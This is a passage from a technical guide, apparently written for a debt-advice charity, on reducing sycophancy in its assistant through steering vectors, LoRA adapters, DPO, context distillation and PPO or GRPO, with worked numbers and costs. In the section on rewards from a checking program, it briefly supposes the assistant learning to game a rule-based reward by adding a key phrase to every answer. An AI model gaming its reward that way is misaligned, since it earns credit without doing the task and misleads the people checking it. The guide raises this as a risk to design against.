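| Dishonest prompt, mirror method | 62 | 54 |

The threshold methods were no better at restoring honesty than the fixed vector, which roughly tied with the target method on Llama and beat both alternatives on Qwen. No method did as well as an honest prompt, so a developer who controls the prompt should fix the prompt first.

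The mirror method's advantage was fewer side effects. On Llama, it reduced MMLU accuracy by about 3 points, compared with about 13 for the fixed vector. The target method lost 16 points because it unnecessarily pushed many neutral tokens that fell below the honesty threshold.

Repetition followed a similar pattern. In conversations of five to ten turns, Llama repeated itself most with the fixed vector and least with the mirror method. In ten-turn conversations with a distressed user, the share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to 18% with the fixed vector and stayed stable with the mirror method. The charity should test for repetition, because people in debt may well have long, distressed conversations with its assistant.

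Adding the fixed vector only to the answer's tokens, instead of to the prompt's as well, cut Llama's honesty score from 75 to 38. On the AxBench benchmark, Bao and colleagues got better results from steering only a few prompt tokens than from steering the whole sequence.

The honesty vector also worked after the model was retrained. Herbster and colleagues trained Llama on risky financial advice, which made it less honest in general. Applying the original model's vector with the target method raised the retrained model's score on an honesty benchmark from 46.2% to 79.4%. The charity might therefore be able to reuse a vector after training an adapter, but it should test the combination again.

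These models have 27 and 70 billion parameters, while the charity's has 8 billion. Herbster and colleagues also haven't tested sycophancy. Their results make the mirror method worth trying if a fixed vector damages other abilities, but they don't show that it works on a small model.

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) limits the change in another way, by steering at most 100 individual numbers instead of whole vectors. In one attention head of Llama 2 7B Chat, changing a single number raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 70.5% to 74.5%, while changing the whole head gave at most 73.7%. The single number was the best of about 32 they tried, so chance probably contributed to its lead.

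### Behaviour improves but knowledge doesn't

Cui and Chen's *Painless Activation Steering* builds vectors from a model's mistakes. It runs the model on labelled questions and collects the ones the model gets wrong. One version pairs each of these questions with the correct answer as a wanted example and with the model's answer as an unwanted one. The charity could do the same with the development cases its prompt fails on, as long as it checks the result on different cases.

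The method improved scores on all 15 behaviour tasks on average across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The best versions gained 10.1 points on tests of social bias, 5.2 on moral judgement and 34.8 on truthfulness and sycophancy. The vectors still added 16 to 18 points on truthfulness and sycophancy when the prompt already contained ten worked examples.

However, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct showed negligible or inconsistent gains on school science and law-exam questions. This is probably because the method adds the same vector for every question, so it can strengthen a tendency but can't supply a missing fact.

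The large gains also come from multiple-choice tests. When Cui and Chen removed the options from the bias questions and had a judge grade free answers, steering still helped, but accuracy was lower than with the options. The charity should therefore expect a gain of less than 34.8 points from an assistant that writes its own replies.

### Open weights and suitable serving software

Activation addition requires access to the model's layers. A hosted service that only accepts and returns text doesn't provide this, so the developer needs open weights and control over the program that runs them.

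Herbster and colleagues used PyTorch hooks, which are small functions that run after a layer and can change its output. Hooks are easy to write for experiments, but fast serving programs may not support them. The charity should check for support first, so that it doesn't search for a vector it can't deploy.

A fixed vector can be applied without a hook. Cui and Chen point out that adding it is equivalent to changing a bias, a constant that a layer adds to its output. The developer can store αv in the model file as a bias on the layer's last feed-forward matrix, provided the serving program supports one there, but the vector then affects every token of every request. The mirror method and per-token strengths can't be stored this way, because the size of the change they make depends on the activation.

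## Training a LoRA adapter on examples and preference pairs

If the assistant still agrees with false claims after the charity has tried a prompt and a steering vector, the charity can train a LoRA adapter. An adapter's effect depends on the input, unlike that of a fixed steering vector, so the assistant can learn to contradict false claims while confirming true ones. The training data can be example answers, preference pairs or both.

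### The LoRA formula

The full LoRA formula adds a scaling factor to the product of two thin matrices described earlier:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here B and A are the thin matrices, r is the rank and α is a number the developer picks. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, A compresses the input to 16 numbers, and B expands them back to 4,096. Each matrix has 65,536 weights, half of the 131,072 counted earlier.

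Training starts with small random numbers in A and zeros in B. BA is then zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as it did before. If B were random too, the adapter would add noise to every layer before any training.

A and B can't both start at zero, because the gradient of each depends on the other. If W̄ is the gradient for the whole matrix, then

B̄ = (α/r)W̄Aᵀ and Ā = (α/r)BᵀW̄

If LoRA's two matrices, A and B, both started at zero, their gradients would be zero and training would never begin. If only B starts at zero, the first step changes B, and A starts to change at the second. Thinking Machines Lab points out that changes to A have little effect while B is still small, so the adapter learns slowly at first. Short runs therefore need a higher learning rate.

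Dividing by r makes it easier to change the rank. BA is a sum of r products, each of one column of B and one row of A, and dividing by r turns the sum into an average. The expected size of the first update is therefore the same at every rank. In practice, the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512.

### When an adapter matches full fine-tuning

*LoRA Without Regret*, by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, includes supervised experiments that compare LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning. The models were Llama 3 and Qwen3, trained for one pass over the instruction-following dataset Tulu 3 and part of the reasoning dataset OpenThoughts3. Each condition was run at several learning rates, so neither method did worse because of a badly chosen rate.

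At high ranks, LoRA's loss fell along almost the same curve as full fine-tuning's. Lower-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened, probably because a small adapter runs out of capacity to store the information in the training data.

Three other findings affect the settings:

- **Learning rate.** A fit to results from 14 models put LoRA's best learning rate at 9.8 times that of full fine-tuning, the source of the tenfold rule mentioned earlier. There is no good explanation yet, and a simple derivation would predict a factor of 64 for a model with the charity's hidden size.
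- **Layers.** Adapters worked best on all the matrices, or at least on the feed-forward ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, attention-only adapters with 250 million weights did worse than feed-forward adapters with 240 million. In the charity's model, the feed-forward matrices hold 81% of each layer's weights.
- **Batch size.** On 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA lost more than full fine-tuning when the batches were large, and a higher rank didn't help. Both methods did best with small batches.

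These experiments measured loss, not the quality of written answers, and none of them tested sycophancy. They show that an adapter can learn as much from a modest dataset as full fine-tuning can, but whether it learns the right behaviour still depends on the dataset.

### Settings for the debt-advice assistant

The charity can estimate whether an adapter has enough capacity for its training data. Thinking Machines Lab cites research showing that networks can store about 2 bits per weight, and estimates that typical training text contains about 1 bit per token. A thousand answers of 300 tokens each therefore contain about 300,000 bits, while the charity's rank-16 adapter has 41.9 million weights and can store about 84 million bits. By this rough count, it would take about 280,000 such answers to fill the adapter.

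Hugging Face's guide to the Thinking Machines Lab experiments recommends rank 256 for supervised training, but its examples use much larger datasets than the charity's. At rank 256, the charity's adapter would need 10.7 GB for its weights, gradients and optimizer state, and would no longer fit on the 24 GB card alongside the 16 GB model.

| Setting | Starting value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Matrices with adapters | all seven in each layer | attention-only adapters learn less |
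| Rank | 16 | ample capacity for 1,000 examples |
| α | 32 | the value in *LoRA Without Regret* |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁴ | between two published settings |
| Batch size | 16 conversations | LoRA handles large batches less well |
| Passes over the data | up to 3 | more passes risk overfitting |

Raghavendra and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for LoRA on models of this size, and the Hugging Face guide gives 2 × 10⁻⁴. A sweep over 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 × 10⁻⁵ would cover both. The charity has little reason to try newer versions of LoRA. In a comparison of 20 of them by He and colleagues, ordinary LoRA with well-chosen settings matched or beat most.

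Each training example should include the 400-token system prompt, because the assistant will have that prompt when it is in use. Training three times on a thousand conversations of 1,300 tokens each means processing 3.9 million tokens. At the speed and price assumed earlier for a rented A100, this takes 27 minutes and costs $0.93.

As with the pairs for the steering vector, about half the examples should contain a true claim that the assistant confirms.

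### How DPO learns from a pair

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of good answers, but never shows the model a bad one. DPO shows it both. For a user's message x, a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, the loss is

L = −log σ(β(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

where

Δ₊ = log π(y₊ | x) − log π_ref(y₊ | x)

Δ₋ = log π(y₋ | x) − log π_ref(y₋ | x)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy made before DPO began. Δ₊ measures how much more likely the preferred answer has become since then, and Δ₋ does the same for the rejected answer. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The loss falls when Δ₊ increases relative to Δ₋.

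The number β controls how far training moves the model from the reference. A larger β keeps the model closer, because a smaller change in the probabilities produces the same fall in loss.

Suppose a user claims her debt will disappear when she moves house. One answer corrects her and the other agrees. The table gives the natural logarithm of each answer's probability.

| Answer | Reference model | After some training | Change |
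|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects her (preferred) | −120 | −118 | +2 |
| Agrees with her (rejected) | −110 | −113 | −3 |

Before training, both changes are zero, so the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. After training, the preferred answer's change exceeds the rejected answer's by 2 − (−3) = 5. With β = 0.1, the loss is now −log σ(0.1 × 5) = 0.474.

The wrong, agreeing answer is still about 150 (e⁵) times as likely as the correction, down from about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times. A falling DPO loss therefore doesn't prove that the assistant has stopped agreeing, and the charity has to test the answers the assistant writes.

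The loss can also fall when both answers become less likely. If the correction's log-probability went from −120 to −122 and the agreeing answer's from −110 to −117, the difference in changes would again be 5 and the loss again 0.474. The lost probability would go to answers outside the pair, which may be worse than both. Plotting the two log-probabilities separately during training shows whether this happens.

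### Preference training on one GPU

DPO uses probabilities from both the model in training and a reference model. With LoRA, the two can share one copy of the weights in memory, because training doesn't change the original weights. The program can switch the adapter off, compute the reference probabilities, and switch it on again. This saves the 16 GB that a separate copy of the charity's model would take.

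If the charity trains on examples first, the reference model for DPO should include the adapter from that stage. The program can keep a frozen copy of that adapter, which takes only 84 MB, and continue training the original. Or it can compute the reference probabilities for all the pairs before DPO starts and store two numbers per pair.

For DPO, Raghavendra and colleagues used β = 0.1, batches of 16 pairs, two passes over the data and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of their supervised rate. These are good starting values for the charity. Processing one pair at a time with gradient checkpointing would take about 22 GB of memory, which is tight on the charity's card. Using a 4-bit base model would reduce this to about 12 GB. On a rented A100, two passes over 2,500 pairs would take a little over two hours and cost $4.64, including the time to compute the reference probabilities.

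*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (Feng and Pilanci, 2026) proposes a cheaper method, COALA, that leaves the language model's weights unchanged. COALA runs the frozen model on the preference data and records the last layer's activations (4,096 numbers for Llama 3.1 8B). It then trains a small two-layer network on them to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. In the final stage, it freezes the network's first layer and trains only the second. This stage is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a solution worse than the best one.

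COALA trained on a single 24 GB RTX 4090, while the DPO runs used LoRA on a 40 GB A100. For Llama 3.1 8B and a set of tutoring conversations, COALA used 18% as much compute as DPO. The main comparisons started from models that had already undergone supervised training, and including that stage for both methods raises the figure to 36%.

The quality results are promising but less clear. With the tutoring data, Llama 3.1 8B won 40.9% of comparisons against a reference model after COALA and 40.7% after DPO, adjusted for answer length. With UltraFeedback, the figures were 20.6% and 18.9%. In a survey about the tutoring answers, 107 people chose COALA's answers 39.1% of the time and DPO's 28.8%, but each figure has a margin of about 9 points.

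COALA's small network scores a finished answer, rather than giving a probability to each next token. The step-by-step description of the method doesn't explain how this score changes the text that the frozen model writes. The charity could use the score to choose among several answers, but the assistant would have to write several for every request. The score may also be too weak for subtle distinctions. On UltraFeedback, the first-stage network for Llama 3.1 8B picked the preferred answer 57.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For now, DPO with an adapter is the safer choice.

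### When to add preference pairs

Supervised examples should come first when the assistant rarely or never writes the kind of answer the charity wants. The assistant learns little from a preference pair when both answers are bad, even if one is slightly better.

Raghavendra and colleagues saw this problem when they applied DPO directly to base models, which often answered maths questions with a number and no working. With 10,000 preference pairs and no supervised examples, Llama 3.1 8B produced attempts at step-by-step reasoning but didn't learn the required format or get many more answers right. When they used less than a tenth of the data budget for supervised examples before DPO, scores on maths tests rose by 15–20%. The charity's instruct model already answers in full sentences, so it starts from a better position than these base models.

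Preference pairs are most useful for claims that the model sometimes corrects and sometimes accepts. Pairing one answer of each kind isolates the difference between correcting and accepting, while a supervised example also teaches its author's style and length.

The charity should start with 1,000 examples, because supervised training alone did best up to that size in the experiments described earlier. If the assistant then corrects most claims but still gives in to confident users, the charity can add preference pairs in which a user insists. These pairs should use new messages, because Raghavendra and colleagues got worse results when they used the same prompts in both stages.

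### Training a prompt into an adapter

The charity may already have a prompt that works but is too long to send with every request. Context distillation trains a model to behave as if the prompt were there. *RoDeL* (2026) describes the standard procedure for a document, and the same steps work for a prompt:

1. Collect or generate a set of user messages.
2. Have the model answer them with the prompt in place. In this role it is the teacher.
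3. Attach a new adapter to the same model and remove the prompt. This version is the student.
4. Train the adapter so that, at each token of the teacher's answers, the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

This is a cheap way to produce training data because nobody has to write or label the answers. The teacher's prompt can also be much longer than the charity would want to use once the model is deployed, with 30 worked examples instead of three.

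Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, change the procedure by having the student write the answers. The teacher sees the prompt c and the student's answer y, and computes what it would have written at each point. The loss is the average difference between the two models' predictions:

L = (1/|y|) Σₜ KL(π(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ π_teacher(· | c, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

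The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. The student gets feedback on its own mistakes, which might never appear in the teacher's answers.

Ye and colleagues tested both versions with prompts for medical questions and for classifying harmful content. Training took 50 steps of 128 questions each. The table shows percent accuracy on about 500 test questions.

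| Model and task | No prompt | Prompt | Trained on teacher's answers | Trained on student's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, safety | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |

The trained models did better without the prompt than the original models did with it. Some of the gaps are small for 500 questions, but all favour the trained models. Their training also included thousands of similar questions, which may explain why they outperformed the prompted originals.

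*Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management* (2026) trains a separate LoRA adapter for each context, but these adapters perform worse than the original model with the right context in its prompt. The charity should compare its adapter with the prompted model on its own test set before it removes the prompt.

It should also decide whether to keep the prompt, because a distilled model may do worse when the prompt is put back. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, trained all the weights of small models in this way and then restored the prompt. Accuracy fell in 8 of 14 set-ups, and the models often gave wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly without the prompt. Standard distillation trains the student only without the prompt, so nothing keeps its behaviour stable when the prompt returns. Adding a loss term that keeps the answers with the prompt close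 to those without it reduced the harm in 12 of the 14 set-ups.

*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) avoids a separate training run for each prompt by training a second network that reads a text and produces an adapter for it in one pass. This makes sense for a service that needs adapters for many documents, but the charity has one prompt and can train one adapter directly.

The parts of a prompt that rarely change are the best candidates for distillation. The charity could train the adapter on the polite corrections and worked examples and keep the debt rules in the prompt. When a law changes, an adviser can edit a rule in a minute, whereas an adapter that had learned the old rule would need retraining.

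### Overfitting and forgetting

An adapter overfits when it memorises its training examples instead of learning the general behaviour. The loss on the training examples keeps falling, while the loss on held-back examples stops falling or rises. The assistant might correct the claim about court letters but still agree with a new claim about bailiffs. The charity should save the adapter after each pass through the training data and test every version on beliefs that don't appear in that data.

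Forgetting is the loss of skills the model had before training. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) measured it with general tests on which a higher score means less forgetting. After training on programming instructions, the score was 0.509 with LoRA at rank 64 and 0.414 with full fine-tuning. LoRA's advantage nearly disappeared in maths at rank 256, where it scored 0.567 after 16 passes through the data and full fine-tuning scored 0.559. Forgetting tended to increase with longer training.

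Distilling a prompt carries the same risk. *Latent Context Compilation* (2026) warns that training one context into the weights often harms a model's general ability to follow instructions. But when Ye and colleagues distilled lessons from solved maths problems into Qwen3-8B, its score on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval barely changed, going from 81.3 to between 80.4 and 81.7 depending on the version.

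To check for forgetting, the charity can run its 300 ordinary test cases before and after training. If the new version does worse, the simplest remedies are fewer training passes or a lower learning rate. The charity can also penalize changes to the weights that matter most for old skills. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), such a penalty preserved about 4 percentage points that plain LoRA lost, but a strong penalty also slowed learning of the new task.

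### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues agree in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) that LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning, but they found cases in which it forgets more. They traced the forgetting to the structure of the weight changes.

Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input direction, v, and produces one output direction, u. The singular value, σ, is the part's strength. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the existing parts, while LoRA added strong new parts whose output directions resembled none of the original ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these new parts intruder dimensions and found them in Llama 2 7B at ranks up to 256.

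Intruder dimensions, the new parts that training adds to a weight matrix, seem to cause much of the forgetting while contributing little to the new skill. In a Llama 2 7B model trained on maths at rank 256, weakening the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix to 30% of its original strength reduced forgetting by a third and maths accuracy by 0.1%. Weakening original parts of similar strength made forgetting worse.

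Three of their results are useful when choosing settings, though most of the detailed tests used RoBERTa, a much smaller model that classifies text:

- At high learning rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. The charity should therefore choose the lowest learning rate that fixes the behaviour.
- Forgetting kept growing after test accuracy had stopped improving. When two saved versions do equally well, the earlier one is probably better.
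- A fixed α of 8 caused more forgetting than α = 2r, with equal accuracy on the new task. At rank 16, α = 2r gives 32, the value the charity is already using.

LoRA did worst when a model was trained on six tasks in a row, with each adapter merged into the weights before the next task began. The model lost earlier skills faster than it did with full fine-tuning, especially at low ranks, because each task added its own intruder dimensions. A charity that merged a new adapter every month might see the same decline. It would do better to train a fresh adapter on the original model each time, using the old and new examples together.

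### Longer answers and weaker refusals

Training can unintentionally change the length of answers. In the maths experiments by Raghavendra and colleagues, the base model's answers averaged 289 characters. After training on 1,000 supervised examples, the average rose to 426, close to the training data's 457. Adding 9,000 preference pairs raised it only to 446. With 10,000 preference pairs and no supervised examples, the average was 568, and many answers rambled, including one that repeated the same line five times.

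DPO can favour length because, if the preferred answers in the data are usually longer, the model can lower the loss by writing more. The charity should compare the average lengths of its preferred and rejected answers before training, and balance them if they differ. Some versions of DPO correct for length in the loss, but balanced data are easier to check. After training, an average answer length well above 300 tokens on ordinary requests would be a warning sign and an extra cost.

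Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, even when every training example is harmless. The adapter changes the same network that the maker trained to refuse, and examples in which the assistant always helps do nothing to preserve those refusals. Neither the training loss nor a test of debt questions would reveal the change.

The charity should run the same set of harmful requests before and after training and count the refusals. About 200 requests give a good chance of detecting a fall in the refusal rate from 90% to 80%. Some should fit the setting, such as a request to forge a payslip or hide money from a court. The test should also include messages from users who mention suicide, to check that the assistant still points them to help, and harmless requests that sound suspicious, to check that it hasn't started refusing those.

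If refusals have weakened, the charity can add harmful requests to the training data, paired with the original model's refusals, and train again. The charity can switch the adapter off and run the original model with the prompt until the new version passes.

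## Full RLHF and what makes it expensive

DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, while in full RLHF the model writes new answers throughout training. Doing this with PPO takes 288 GB of memory for the charity's model. The developer also has to train the reward model and keep an unstable training process under control.

### From example answers to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic RLHF recipe, which turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers the model already sometimes writes. The charity's instruct model has already been through this stage, so a short run on the charity's 1,000 examples should be enough.

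The next stage trains the reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model whose last matrix produces a single score instead of a probability for every token. For a message x, a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, the loss is

L = −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

where r is the score. The DPO loss has the same form, with changes in log-probability in place of scores. If the reward model gives a polite correction 1.2 and an agreeing answer 0.4, the difference is 0.8. The model then puts the chance that people prefer the correction at σ(0.8) = 69%, and the loss is 0.37. Only differences matter, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing.

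InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by labelers whose data they weren't trained on. Labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so there was little room to do better. Even a good reward model of general preferences therefore gets about three in ten comparisons wrong. The charity's reward model could be more accurate, because its advisers would label by a clear rule.

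### One PPO update with numbers

In each round of PPO, the actor generates answers and the reward model scores them. The program subtracts a penalty for drifting from the reference model, compares the remaining reward with the critic's estimate at each token, and then updates the actor and the critic.

The penalty for each token is β(log π − log π_ref), where π is the actor's probability for that token and π_ref is the reference model's. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, set β to 0.05 in most of their runs.

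Suppose a user asks whether his debt will lapse, and the actor writes a three-token answer, "It won't lapse". The reward model gives it a score of 1.

| Token | log π − log π_ref | Penalty | Reward from here to the end | Critic's estimate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| won't | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| lapse | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

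The advantage is the actual reward minus the critic's estimate. Once the answer contains "won't", the critic's estimate is already high, so the advantage for "lapse" is small. Most programs also smooth the advantages across neighbouring tokens.

The update raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the others. To prevent large jumps, PPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A)

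where A is the advantage and ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the actor wrote the answer. If "won't" had a probability of 30%, the actor gains nothing in this round from raising it above 36%. The critic's weights change too, so that next time its first estimate is closer to 0.92 than to 0.50.

### Why generation takes so long

A model can read a whole prompt in one pass, but it has to write an answer one token at a time. For each new token, the GPU reads all the weights from memory, which is 16 GB for the charity's model. An A100 reads about 2,000 GB a second, so it can generate a single answer at no more than about 125 tokens a second, using less than 1% of its arithmetic speed. Generating many answers at once is more efficient because the GPU reads the weights once per step for the whole batch. But the update has to wait for the longest answer in the batch,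 as *History Rhymes* (2025) points out, and GPUs that finish early sit idle.

Generation usually takes at least half of the training time. *RLHFSpec* (2025) reports more than 68% for PPO with four models, and *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) measured at least 50% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four GPUs. Longer answers increase the share. In *History Rhymes*, generation took 84–91% of the time when the answer limit was 16,000 tokens and over 95% when it was 32,000 or more.

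Ivison and colleagues also report more than 95%, with answers of at most 1,024 tokens. They cut one run from 60 hours to 12 by having the model answer 512 prompts at a time instead of 64. The average benchmark score fell by 0.6 points, because the model had already changed by the time it learned from the later answers in each batch.

### The cost of one run for the charity

Suppose the charity uses 20,000 prompts and the actor generates four 300-token answers to each. That makes 80,000 answers and 24 million generated tokens. Each prompt has 1,000 tokens, including the system prompt, so the models process 1,300 tokens per answer, or 104 million in all.

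The table assumes rented A100s at $2.09 an hour, with the reading and writing speeds used earlier for the steering search. Scoring and updating run at 35% of the GPU's rated speed. The updates use gradient checkpointing, because four 80 GB GPUs have only 32 GB left after loading the models and their optimizer state.

| Step | Work | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing answers | actor reads 20 million tokens and writes 24 million | 7.8 | $16 |
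| Scoring | reference, reward model and critic each read 104 million | 12.7 | $27 |
| Updating | actor and critic each train on 104 million | 33.9 | $71 |
| Total | | 54.4 | $114 |

On four GPUs, this takes about 14 hours. Training the reward model once on 10,000 pairs adds about 4 GPU-hours, or $9. Labeling the pairs costs between $11 and $6,700, depending on whether a model or people do it. DPO with LoRA cost $4.64 in GPU time.

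Generation takes only 14% of the time in this estimate, mainly because the charity's prompts are more than three times as long as its answers, and scoring and updating process the whole prompt again for every answer. The estimate assumes efficient generation and no idle GPUs, so it is close to a minimum.

Measured runs were slower, even though they trained only adapters. Santacroce and colleagues needed 18.75 seconds per answer for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100, handling one answer at a time. Generating and scoring took 17.23 of those seconds. At that speed, the charity's 80,000 answers would take 417 GPU-hours and cost $871. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a run with up to 12,800 short answers took 32 GPU-hours. At that rate, 80,000 answers would take 200 GPU-hours and cost $418.

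### Unstable runs and staff time

A PPO run can fail without an obvious fault in the code or data. Ivison and colleagues found that training for more than one pass over the prompts sometimes made the model collapse entirely, and that repeated updates on the same answers also destabilised it. In one experiment with Llama 3 8B, they changed only the mix of training prompts, adding more maths and code, and the average score fell from 65.8 to 58.9. The reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6.

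Small batches can also hurt performance. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained a 34-billion-parameter model to write programs. With basic PPO and batches of 64, its success rate on introductory problems fell from 38.6% to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model raised it to 44.4%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on conversations improved even with basic PPO, and the same three changes added little. The charity's task is closer to the conversations, so it may have fewer problems.

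In each stage of Olmo 3's post-training, more than 91% of the compute went to development runs rather than final ones, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026). If the charity made eight PPO runs, the same number as in its LoRA plan, the GPUs would cost $910 at the calculated speed and about $3,300 at the speed in *A Long Way to Go*.

Staff time would probably cost more than the GPUs. *From Base to Reasoning Model*, by the AI company Pluralis, describes how one researcher reproduced a full post-training pipeline on a single machine "in a matter of weeks". That pipeline had more stages than the charity needs, but the charity is also less likely to employ someone with the relevant experience. Four weeks of an engineer's time at $400 a day would cost $8,000.

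### GRPO and other methods without a critic

GRPO replaces the critic with a comparison between answers to the same prompt. The actor writes a group of answers, and the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four answers score 1.0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3. Their advantages are 1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1.

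Dropping the critic reduces the memory the charity needs from 288 GB to 160 GB and the calculated run from 54 GPU-hours to 33, which would cost $69. But GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If an answer opens by agreeing with the user and then corrects them, GRPO can't reward the correction while penalising the opening. As with preference pairs, the model also learns nothing from a group whose answers are all equally good or bad.

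Larger groups make identical scores less likely but require generating more responses. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model benefited from groups of 16 instead of 4 on school maths problems, while models with 4 and 7 billion parameters gained little.

REINFORCE is an older and simpler algorithm that, like GRPO, needs no critic. It raises the log-probability of each answer in proportion to its score minus a baseline, which can be the average score of the other answers in the group. The best answer above would then have a weight of 1.0 − 0.33 = 0.67.

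### Rewards from a checking program

For some tasks, a program can replace the reward model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, learned from rules that checked whether its final answer was correct and its format was right. Türkoğlu reports that the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The checks take little compute, and it is harder to earn a high score with a bad answer than with a reward model.

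A program can't check for tact, because the same sentence can comfort one person and patronise another. Honesty is also difficult to check, because a program would have to compare an answer with what the model "believes". Ouyang and colleagues point out that nobody can read this from the model, so they measured whether its statements were true.

A program could check part of what the charity wants. In training, the assistant could end each answer with the label "claim right" or "claim wrong", and the program would compare it with an adviser's label. This would reward correct judgements, but the assistant could still give the right label after a vague or agreeable reply. Rewarding a key phrase from the correct rule would be worse, because the assistant could learn to add the phrase to every answer.

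For open-ended text, even GRPO usually needs a reward model. *GOPO* (2026) used published reward models to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on chat and summaries. Using a published reward model would save the charity some work, but it may score agreeable answers higher than correct ones.

### InstructGPT's compute and results

InstructGPT made RLHF look cheap. Its compute is measured in petaflop/s-days, each of which is a million billion operations a second for a day.

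| Training of the 175-billion-parameter model | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| PPO | 60 | 1.6% |

People preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But GPT-3 was a base model, so the comparison combines the effects of supervised training and PPO. The charity's model has already had both supervised and preference training, so it should gain much less.

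InstructGPT also had the charity's problem, sometimes accepting a false premise in a question. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training set contained too few such prompts. PPO is therefore unlikely to fix sycophancy unless the charity's training prompts include plenty of false claims.

### PPO and DPO compared

Ivison and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with both methods on the same preference data. The table gives benchmark scores out of 100, including PPO scores for two sizes of reward model.

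| Skill | Supervised only | DPO | PPO, 8B reward model | PPO, 70B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 59.2 | 71.4 | 69.6 | 72.8 |
| Instruction following | 42.6 | 50.4 | 56.0 | 55.8 |
| Reasoning | 58.6 | 56.2 | 57.0 | 60.8 |
| Coding | 56.4 | 55.6 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| Average of six skills | 61.3 | 64.1 | 64.9 | 65.8 |

DPO provided most of the average gain. PPO with an 8-billion-parameter reward model added 0.8 points but did worse on truthfulness, the skill closest to what the charity wants. In similar experiments with a 13-billion-parameter model, PPO beat DPO by an average of 0.7 points across five datasets. The choice of preference data mattered much more. DPO's average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. PPO took three days on a large cluster, plus ten hours for the reward model, while DPO took nine hours.

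PPO had a clearer advantage in the experiments by Xu, Fu and colleagues. GPT-4 compared answers from two versions of Llama 2 7B, one trained with PPO and the other with DPO. It preferred the PPO version's answers 42% of the time and the DPO version's 30%, with 28% ties. On a safety dataset, PPO produced safe answers 99.5% of the time and DPO 95.8%, and PPO's answers were also more helpful. But PPO did no better than supervised training when a 7-billion-parameter model wrote programs.

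Part of the difference may come from which answers each method trains on. With DPO, bad answers outside the training pairs can become more likely without being penalized, whereas PPO scores the answers the model writes. Xu, Fu and colleagues also tested a cheaper compromise that repeats three steps over several rounds: the model writes new answers, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. This matched PPO on safety but not on helpfulness. Controlled experiments in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) suggest that the separate preference model is a key reason why such repeated rounds beat ordinary DPO.

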